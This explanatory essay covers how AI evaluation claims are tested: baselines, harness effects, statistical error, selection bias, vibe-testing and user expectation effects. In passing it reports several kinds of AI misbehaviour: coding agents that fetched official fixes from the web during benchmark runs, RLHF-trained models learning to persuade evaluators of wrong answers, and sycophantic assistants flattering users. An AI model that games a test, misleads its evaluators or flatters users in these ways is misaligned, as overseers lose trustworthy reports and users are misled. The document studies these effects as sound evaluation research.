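# Baselines and Repeatable Tests Versus Impressions of Improvement in AI Development

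## What it means to say that a model is better

A company announces that its new language model writes better code than the last one. A programmer rewords the instructions for a chatbot and finds that its answers are better. Some of these claims rest on a test that another person could repeat, while many rest on an impression that may well be right but that nobody else can check. The vocabulary for telling them apart comes mostly from ordinary experimental practice.

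The claim "the assistant got smarter after I changed its instructions" leaves out the point of comparison, which could be yesterday's version, the same assistant with no instructions, or the person working alone. It also leaves out the tasks, and a change that helps with short bug fixes may do nothing for a tax question. Other missing details are the time and money spent and who used the assistant, in this case the person who wrote the instructions and knows how to get the best from them. The claim also doesn't account for chance, because a language model often answers differently when given the same task twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran unchanged coding systems many times on one set of tasks and found that the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked.

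### The model and the software around it

A model is a trained network, a very large collection of numbers that turns incoming text into outgoing text. The incoming text, called the prompt, usually contains standing instructions from the developer, which the user never sees, and the user's request.

A model needs a harness to open a file or run a program. The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory, and collects its answers. In a coding tool, the harness runs the commands the model generates, returns the results to the model, and trims the conversation when it grows too long. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a test of an "agent" (a model that works through a task in many steps) always tests the model and harness together.

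A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A system's pass rate is the share of tasks it completes correctly. Much of the evidence on coding tools comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A repair passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

These distinctions matter because a product can change while the model inside it stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code, running each release twice on the same 50 tasks with the same model. The pass rate varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, but the average use of tokens (word fragments, the unit by which providers charge) rose by over 70% between the early releases and the latest ones. Two releases a day apart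 both passed 26% of the tasks, but the later one used 52% more tokens after developers had rewritten its search tools and changed how the model saw their output. Updates like these often install themselves, and users who notice a decline tend to blame the model even when only the harness has changed.

How much the harness affects a score is less settled. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on one coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. Gaps like that are a good reason to name the harness when reporting a score. But Liu and Han (2026) observe in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that most published comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once. They ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated the same combinations with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, switching the harness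 changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks (the median over all pairs of runs), and rerunning the same harness also changed 13%.

The choice of harness affected cost more than the pass rate. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in one harness and 1.36 in another, with no detectable gain from the extra spending. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a revised coding benchmark, reports something similar for the model Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. Anyone who calls one of these harnesses "better" has to decide whether cost counts.

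### Better than what

A baseline is the fixed reference point that a new model, method or tool has to beat when both are tested under the same conditions. It is usually the previous version of the system, the same system without the new component, or people doing the work without AI.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a change counts as an improvement, as a test of instructions for coding agents shows. Programmers often put standing instructions for these agents in a project file called AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the same 138 tasks with no such file, with one written by an AI, and with one written by the project's developers. The developers' files beat the AI-written ones, by a gap that chance would produce about 4 times in 100 if the two were equally good. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised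 the success rate by only 2.4% on average, a gap that chance would produce about 21 times in 100 if the files made no difference. Both kinds of file made the agents take more steps, and the AI-written ones raised the cost by more than a fifth.

A programmer who replaces a machine-written file with a carefully written one and reports that the assistant is smarter may be right, but deleting the file might have worked about as well for less money.

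Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents followed the instructions in such files, which helps explain why the files feel effective. When a file mentioned a particular package-management tool, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, against fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files. A user can see the agent following the instructions, but the share of solved tasks doesn't change much.

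An ablation removes one component of a system at a time to see how much each contributes, and its simplest form compares the system with and without a single part. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports an ablation of instruction files with two newer agents, 15 to 17 tasks, and three repeats of everything. Claude Code passed 53% of its attempts with no file and 56% with the full file. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 59% and 57%. This is decent evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one, since Khatri estimates that a reliable test for a 10-point difference would need 120 to 200 tasks. An ablation is harder to interpret when it changes more than one thing at once, as happened in a third condition where the agent looked up reference pages on demand. For two of the three projects, those pages held ten or more times as many words as the original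 file, so any difference there could have come from the extra material or from the way the agent received it.

An ablation can also show a large improvement. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two settings of one harness under a tight limit on how much text the model could see at once. One setting kept the conversation in full. The other shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With the same model, the second setting raised the number of tasks solved completely from 43 to 72 out of 169. This shows that the two changes together helped under that limit, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

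With the previous version as the baseline, a lot depends on which previous version. In the Qwen Code series, release 0.3.0 passed 33% of the tasks and its immediate predecessor 26%, which looks like a good release. Release 0.0.14, many versions earlier, had passed 39%. (Seven points on 50 tasks is three or four tasks, and about one task in eight came out differently when Ben Sghaier and colleagues simply ran the same release twice. Neither gap deserves much weight on its own.)

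Work without AI is the most important baseline for someone deciding whether to use an AI tool at all, and tools often compare least favorably with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult a chatbot, while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Those with a chatbot chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases.

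That is better than the 20% expected from guessing, but the control group did about equally well, so the chatbot added nothing. When the same chatbots received the whole scenario directly and answered alone, they chose correctly 56.3% of the time, so accuracy fell when people used them. The loss was far greater when the task was to name a relevant medical condition. The chatbots alone named one in 94.9% of cases, people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group did better than the people with chatbots. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing the facts out of a user. Even so, showing that a model can diagnose a condition would not show that people diagnose better with it, and each claim would need its own baseline.

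### Running it again, and running something else

A tester who has a baseline and a score can then ask how far to trust the difference between them. A repeat runs the same test on the same systems again to show how much of the result was luck. This requires a re-runnable evaluation, which is a test specified and recorded well enough for someone else to run it and compare results. An independent re-run is one done by people who did not make the original claim. A replication with new tasks checks whether the result comes from the systems themselves or only from the tasks that the first tester happened to use.

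One apparent finding in Liu and Han's data failed each of these checks. They ran a DeepSeek model on 445 tasks with three harnesses, and in the first run the harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That gap would have been statistically significant by a standard test, so someone who had done only the second run would have reported a harness effect. Over both runs combined, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

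On the 45 hardest tasks, the same model gave a more repeatable result. OpenCode passed 27 tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and then 20, so OpenCode led both times, by an average of 14 points. On the other 445 tasks, the two were less than 2 points apart. OpenCode may help this model only on hard tasks, or 45 tasks may be too few, and running the same 45 again would not settle which.

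Repeating a test, however many times, doesn't show that it measures the right thing. A test has construct validity to the extent that a high score indicates the ability the test claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that without construct validity a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. In early runs where Liu and Han's agents could reach the internet, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from the project's public page in 71% of their attempts. The results would have been highly repeatable, but they would have measured the ability to look up an answer. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection.

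In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues also gave their chatbots multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, on the same conditions as the scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The exam may be a good measure of medical knowledge, but it was a poor guide to what happened when users gave the model only some of the symptoms.

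### Memory as a baseline

Everyday claims of improvement rarely have a recorded baseline. The user compares today's tool with a memory of last month's. In the meantime, the work has usually changed, and the user has learned what to ask for and what to avoid. The user has also grown used to the tool, so an answer that once seemed astonishing is now expected.

Medical researchers have studied this problem because doctors often have to ask patients whether they feel better. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, illustrate it with an invented patient who rates his health today at 5 out of 10. Looking back six months, he would now rate his health then at 9. He thinks he said 6 at the time, but the doctor's file records a 3. He has improved by two points according to the file but declined by four according to his present judgement. The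 discrepancy comes partly from response shift, a change in the standard by which he judges his health, and partly from recall bias, or misremembering.

Their real patients, 101 older people in an Australian hospital, showed the same thing on a scale from 0 to 100. The recorded ratings rose by about 9 points between admission and discharge. The rise was about 27 points when measured from where the patients at discharge believed they had started. When McPhail and Haines asked the patients what number they had given at admission, the average answer was 47.5, but the recorded average was 63.2. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to faulty recall. That may be right, but the patients may not have distinguished between their past health and their past rating, since they answered both questions in one sitting and gave nearly the same number to each.

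*Painful Memories*, a study of 482 older emergency patients, found an error in the same direction. Three months later, patients remembered their pain as 5.6 out of 10, on average, when they had reported 4.4. A person who remembers an old tool as worse than it was will overestimate how much the new one has improved. These studies did not involve software, and a user could just as well remember an old model as better than it was. But they show how large the error can be. In the hospital case, the rise that patients perceived was nearly three times the recorded one. Writing down impressions at the time prevents misremembering, but the user's standard can still shift, so a "7" from January may not mean the same as a "7" from June. A fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring addresses both problems.

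People can misjudge an improvement even when they remember accurately, because they tend to try something new when the old thing has just let them down. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes the medical version: patients with fluctuating symptoms seek treatment when the symptoms peak, and on average they would have improved afterwards anyway. This is called regression to the mean. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, shows how large it can be. Among chronically ill members of a health plan, the costliest fifth averaged $20,000 to $27,000 in one year, depending on the disease, and $7,000 to $10,000 in the next, although no programme to reduce their costs was running. The average for the cheapest fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000.

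If scores follow a bell curve, the expected drop on a second measurement for a group picked for its high scores is C × σ × (1 − ρ). Here σ is the standard deviation (how widely the scores spread), ρ is the correlation between the two measurements, and C measures how extreme the chosen group is (about 1.4 for the top fifth). Linden simulated costs with a standard deviation of $1,350. The top fifth fell by about $1,417 on the second measurement when the correlation was 0.25, and by about $472 when it was 0.75. Noisier measurements therefore produce a larger drop, which can look like an improvement even though nobody caused it.

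One person's impression of how well an AI tool works is a very noisy measurement. Suppose an assistant has a fixed 70% chance of solving each request, and its user rewrites the instructions after it fails three times in a row. The assistant will then solve 70% of requests on average even if the new instructions have no effect, so the rewrite may seem to have helped. Similarly, a user who adopts a tool after a lucky first afternoon will probably think it has become worse, even if it hasn't changed.

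A team can compare two versions fairly by running the old one again alongside the new one, on the same tasks. Even careful teams need to do this. Anthropic's guide recommends starting a test set with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This is a sensible way to find tasks that matter to users, but some of those failures were bad luck, and the old version would pass some of the tasks on a second try. A team that compares the new version with the recorded failures, instead of a fresh run of the old one, is therefore likely to overestimate the improvement.

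## How large a difference in scores must be before it counts

Suppose a coding tool passed 58% of a 50-task test last month and passes 54% today, a difference of two tasks. Whether this shows that the tool has become worse depends on how much its score would vary if nothing had changed, which a short calculation can estimate for a simple test.

### The standard error of a pass rate

We can treat each task as a toss of a weighted coin. The system passes with probability p and scores 1, or fails with probability 1 − p and scores 0, so its average score is p. A pass lies 1 − p above the average and a failure lies p below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the average, so it equals p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

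If the tasks are independent, their variances add up, so the number of passes in n tasks has a variance of n × p(1 − p). Turning that number into a pass rate means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score, is the square root of what remains:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 50 tasks and a pass rate of 58%, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Chance errors in an average roughly follow a bell curve, so about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The 95% interval for the tool's score is therefore 58% plus or minus about 14 points, or 44% to 72%.

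Today's score also has an error. The variance of the difference between two unrelated scores is the sum of their variances, which here gives a standard error of about 10 points. The fall of 4 points is less than half of that, so it is hardly evidence that the tool has changed or that it has stayed the same.

These statistical methods aren't new, but AI developers were slow to use them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged developers to report the standard error beside every score. At the time, reports usually put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

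### How many tasks a test needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, so they count a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. They also ask for 80% power. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be detected only half the time, because the measured difference falls below the true one as often as above it. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

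A reliable test for a fall from 58% to 54% therefore needs a standard error of 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4 points. Solving for the number of tasks gives:

n = 2.8² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.04² ≈ 2,400

That is 2,400 independent tasks for the old version and another 2,400 for the new one. With 50 tasks each, the test would reliably detect only a fall of about 27 points or more, which is nearly half of the tool's pass rate. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many tasks.

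### Comparing two systems task by task

The figure of 2,400 assumes that the two versions attempt unrelated sets of tasks. A paired comparison, in which both attempt the same tasks, needs fewer. Suppose systems A and B attempt the same 500 tasks, and A alone solves 60 while B alone solves 40. They both pass or both fail the other 400, so those tasks can't be used to tell which system is better. A leads by 20 tasks, or 4 percentage points.

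The standard error comes from scoring each task +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.04, and the average square is 0.20, the share of tasks on which the systems disagree. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, 0.20 − 0.04², so the standard error is √(0.198 / 500), or 2 points. If each system had been tested on a separate set of 500 tasks, the standard error would have been about 3 points, and A's 4-point lead would have been 1.3 standard errors instead of 2. At this rate of disagreement, a test needs about 970 shared tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference.

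Even a difference of 2 standard errors is borderline. If A and B were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, and 100 tosses split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about 5.7% of the time. The bell-curve approximation puts it at 4.6%. At a 5% threshold, the same result is therefore significant by the approximation but not by the exact calculation.

Pairing requires task-by-task results, which announcements often omit. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found from comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of a single score. For a score of 58% on 500 tasks, that gives 2.2 points, close to the 2 points calculated above. A reader who knows only the two scores and the number of tasks can use this for a rough check.

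### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

Chance affects a score in at least three ways. The tasks are a sample, and another equally reasonable sample might have been easier. The system may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Finally, a system tends to pass or fail related tasks together, so ten variations on one problem carry less information than ten unrelated problems.

Repeated runs reduce only the run-to-run randomness in a score. In Miller's analysis, the variance of a score is (T + R / K) / n, where n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per task. T measures how much the system's chance of success differs from task to task, and R is the average variance between runs on the same task. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, T is 1/12 and R is 1/6. A second run cuts the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half, but no number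 of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller calculates that when two models are compared on 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same calculation, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

Repeats can help much more than this in practice. Wang found that run-to-run randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of tasks once the comparison is paired. In his example, two models each pass about half of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming tasks. Their scores must differ by 11 points for statistical significance if the tester ignores the pairing and takes one answer per task. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

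The number of runs needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the power analysis for the repeated coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues. It takes about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. All those runs use the same 500 tasks, so 36 runs could establish a 1-point gain on those tasks but not whether it would appear on another 500.

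A model's temperature controls how much chance enters its choice of words, and some testers set it to zero to try to remove the randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied at zero, partly because of rounding and parallel processing in the software that runs the model. Setting the temperature to zero also lowered one system's average pass rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so its score at zero did not show how well it performed at its original temperature.

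Miller gives another reason not to set the temperature to zero. The model will then always get right a yes-or-no question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one that it used to get right 40% of the time. This replaces randomness between runs with larger differences between questions, which repeating the test can't average out.

Related tasks can make a score even less reliable. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) gave a small model school mathematics problems made from templates, each of which yields many variants of one problem. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The model had attempted every problem 16 times, so further runs would hardly have reduced this variation. In the 10-template tests, the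 usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Survey statisticians describe this loss by the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per cluster and ρ is the correlation between tasks in the same cluster. With 10 variants per template and a correlation of 0.74, which Qiu estimated from separate questions, the factor is 7.7. The 100 problems are then worth about 13 independent ones. (The measured loss was larger still, because the 100-template draws used up a large share of the available templates, which made their scores unusually steady.)

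Coding tasks from the same software project resemble one another much less. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu put the typical correlation at about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. In reading tests with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error on one benchmark and raised it by 10% on another. A tester can't guess the size of the correction from the number of questions.

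### Where the guidance conflicts

Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger unseen population, because tests are usually meant to measure a skill. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, ask evaluators to choose between measuring benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. According to NIST's summary, the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

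Wang is stricter and regards error bars that reflect only run-to-run randomness as a mistake on most tests. He accepts them only when the specific questions matter, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public. This seems right for comparing the general ability of two models, but it is too strict for monitoring a product. Running the same 50 tasks every day for 48 days gives 2,400 attempts, but not 2,400 independent tasks. Those runs could still show that the tool has become worse at the 50 tasks, which would be good evidence that something in it has changed. But they would be a poor basis for estimating how much worse it has become for everyone else.

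In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using the bell-curve approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies that approximation only for large samples. If a system passes 20 tasks out of 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better for scores near 0% or 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumed spread of possible accuracies and updates it with the results. For 20 out of 20, both have a lower limit of about 84%.

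In simulated tests with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. On small samples, intervals from Miller's methods for clustered and paired questions also contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and only Bayesian methods that modelled the clusters or pairs came close to 95%. The simulations favoured the Bayesian intervals somewhat, since the analysis often assumed the same spread of accuracies that had generated the data. When the assumptions didn't match the data, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

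The choice of formula hardly matters for the coding tool at 58%, because the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 71%, almost the same as before. The choice matters much more when a test is very short or a system has nearly mastered it. The AIME, a mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has 15 problems per paper, so each problem counts for almost 7 points. Tests this short are one reason for re-evaluations such as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, roughly what a paired test needs to detect a 3-point difference under favourable assumptions. Bowyer and colleagues have little objection to his formula for tests of that size.

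The NIST guidance also promotes generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. Across 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods, but it required more assumptions about the data. It can also show where repeated runs would be worthwhile. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about logical fallacies and the other about tables of data. Their answers to the same question were less consistent on the fallacy set, so repeated runs would help more there.

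*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a simpler mixed model reproduces Miller's paired and clustered results for two systems and extends them to any number of systems.

### Picking the best of many

The calculations so far assume a single comparison, chosen in advance. A ranking of nine models involves 36 comparisons. If all nine were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce almost two false differences on average. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine models with a correction for this and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant.

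The error is larger when a tester tries many variants and reports the winner's score. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true pass rate of 58%, and each is tested on 50 tasks. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 7 points, the winning prompt will score around 71%, about 13 points above its true rate. On new tasks, its score will fall back to around 58%.

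This assumes that the errors of the 20 prompts are independent. When all the prompts attempt the same tasks, an easy set of tasks raises every score. Hu and Tang (2026) show in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this shared error adds nothing to the winner's expected advantage. If half the variance is shared, the overstatement falls from 13 points to about 9.

Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates test scores in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a small language model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the top scorer if it beat the current version. With 16 test questions, reused in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one setting, sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points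 while accuracy on the unused questions did not improve.

GEPA, a published tool for optimising prompts, also overstated its gains when it started from an already strong program and used 16 questions. It reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Public rankings can reward the same kind of selection. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing 10 variants raised the top score by about 100 points, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Tests on the real site showed that submitting several variants could help even when the underlying models were identical.

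The remedy is to measure the winner again on tasks not used to choose it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the shortlist of candidates first, then using a separate pool of questions for the reported score. Hu and Tang tried a small-scale version, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points, as large as many of the gains people hope to find.

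Accepting only statistically significant changes worked less well. On a task of classifying questions by type, the real improvement in Hu and Tang's systems was 7 to 12 points smaller under that rule than when they kept whatever scored better, because a small test can rarely prove that a good change is good. A noisy score can be reasonable to use for choosing a prompt and still be a bad estimate of how much the prompt helps.

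The same arithmetic applies to someone who tries three prompts on five requests each and picks a favourite. If all three have a true success rate of 58%, the best of them will succeed on 76% of its requests on average. About 60% of the time, the best prompt will beat the worst by at least two requests out of five, enough to leave the impression that one prompt works and another doesn't. Trying the favourite on five new requests would remove the bias from picking the highest scorer, but the standard error of its new score would still be 22 percentage points.

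## Judging a model by trying it out

Most people try out a new model by giving it a few of their own requests, reading the answers without scoring them, and forming an opinion. Developers call this vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers about it in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026). Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

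The volunteers mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared two models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they work. They most often chose fit when asked what benchmarks fail to measure. Nearly all the volunteers had technical jobs and 92% used AI every day, so the survey can't show how common vibe-testing is among ordinary users. It also can't show whether the benchmark or the volunteer's impression was wrong when the two differed.

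Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and YouTube. The reviewers asked the models different things and wanted different things from the answers, so two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of models without either making a mistake. To use a verdict, a reader needs to know what the reviewer was looking for.

### The same problems for different users

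To measure how much this matters, Itzhak and colleagues took 100 short programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark and had a language model rewrite them for four imagined users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. As a control, they also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. Two models then answered each version. If only one model's program passed the benchmark's tests, that model won. Otherwise, language models judged which answer the imagined user would prefer.

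In one contest, GPT-5.1 faced GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model. GPT-5.1 won the following shares of the comparisons:

| Imagined user | Original problems | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Rewriting the problems for the user reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate learner, while neutral rewording changed little. GPT-5.1 also overtook the older GPT-4o for these two users, as its win rate rose from 9% to 94% for the beginner and from 16% to 77% for the intermediate learner. But the larger of two Qwen models won 54% of the beginner's comparisons under all three wordings.

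The likely reason is that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions with little explanation, whereas GPT-OSS-20B explained its code, which a beginner might well prefer. But when the request made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 explained more too. The original problems had compared the models' default styles, which a user can change by adding a sentence to the request.

There is little evidence that real users would agree. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were being compared and were also two of the three judges. Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons, which the researchers had picked partly because the automated judges agreed on them. The students agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original problems. On the rewritten problems, of which they saw only eight, agreement was low and the result was inconclusive. The reversals depend on the judges' verdicts on the rewritten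 problems, which the students did not confirm.

### Expecting an AI to help

A person trying out a model usually knows its name and has read something about it. Psychologists have tested the effect of such knowledge by telling people that an AI is helping them when none is, much as doctors test a drug against a placebo.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave 369 people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI was watching them through the webcam and choosing puzzles of suitable difficulty. Those who believed they had AI support expected to do better but made about as many errors as the others. In a second experiment, 100 people worked both with and without the imaginary AI. Even after finishing, they thought they had done better with it, but their error rates again did not differ significantly.

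A sham AI may also change the work itself slightly. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen, with a sham AI system switched on for half the trials. They told about half the participants that the system made people perform worse and feel more stressed, but this warning made no clear difference. On average, participants credited the system with about 13 extra correct answers out of 200. They actually gained between one and two, and responded 7 milliseconds faster. Practice alone made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment. If this small effect of the sham AI is real, even an objective comparison between people with and without an AI tool could include some benefit from believing in the tool.

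The placebo effect doesn't always appear. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students use an ordinary computer mouse in three rounds and told them it was AI-assisted in two. The students' expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. But their ratings of effort and ease of use afterwards did not differ reliably between rounds, and neither did their speed and accuracy. In interviews, however, students called the supposedly AI-assisted mouse "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected a trick. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect on the ratings. Still, the contrast is a problem for vibe-testing, because a typical online review of a model is more like the interviews than the questionnaires.

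*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how a language model's description affects the people using it. Each of the 162 participants saw a page that described one of six GPT or Claude models accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. They then used the model to generate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, people whose model was oversold rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, while people whose model was undersold rated it at 4.8. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. Frequent chatbot users were as susceptible to the descriptions as everyone else.

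The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. People's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, and the quality of their work did not predict the change. Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself".

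That conclusion is too strong for the data. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. A quality measure this noisy could easily miss a moderate link between quality and opinion. The data better support the simpler finding that people rate a model differently depending on what they have been told about it, and that an hour or so of use may not correct this.

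### Answers that persuade

Hiding a model's name from raters doesn't help when the answers themselves give the wrong impression. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) describes an early example, involving cheaper models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters often rated the imitations as good as ChatGPT or better, and so did GPT-4 when used as a judge. On various benchmarks, though, training on more imitation data brought little improvement and sometimes made the models worse. The raters had noticed a real improvement, because the models often ignored instructions before this training and stayed on task after it. But the raters could not tell from the answers how little else had improved.

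Training a model on people's approval can make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model to produce more of the answers people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes how this training taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also tried rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong answers, though the increase was much smaller than under the usual training. On reading questions, these models often gave the right answer with an unconvincing explanation, which left evaluators unsure. Someone trying out the models would have had trouble noticing that they had improved.

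More recent work has focused on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

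By contrast, participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), who didn't know which model they were using, if anything disliked a version with extra sycophancy. The two results are compatible if ordinary assistants already flatter users about as much as users like. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found evidence for this by giving one model four sets of instructions. With no special instructions, the model already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. Making it more sycophantic did not raise its ratings, but telling it to put accuracy before agreement lowered them.

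The accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. Participants nevertheless found it less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. They had little opportunity to benefit from the extra accuracy, though they could notice the disagreement, so their ratings don't show that people dislike accuracy. One task was to discuss questions with no agreed answer, such as a four-day working week. In the other, participants used the assistant's feedback to improve their emails, and the final emails were about equally good with every version.

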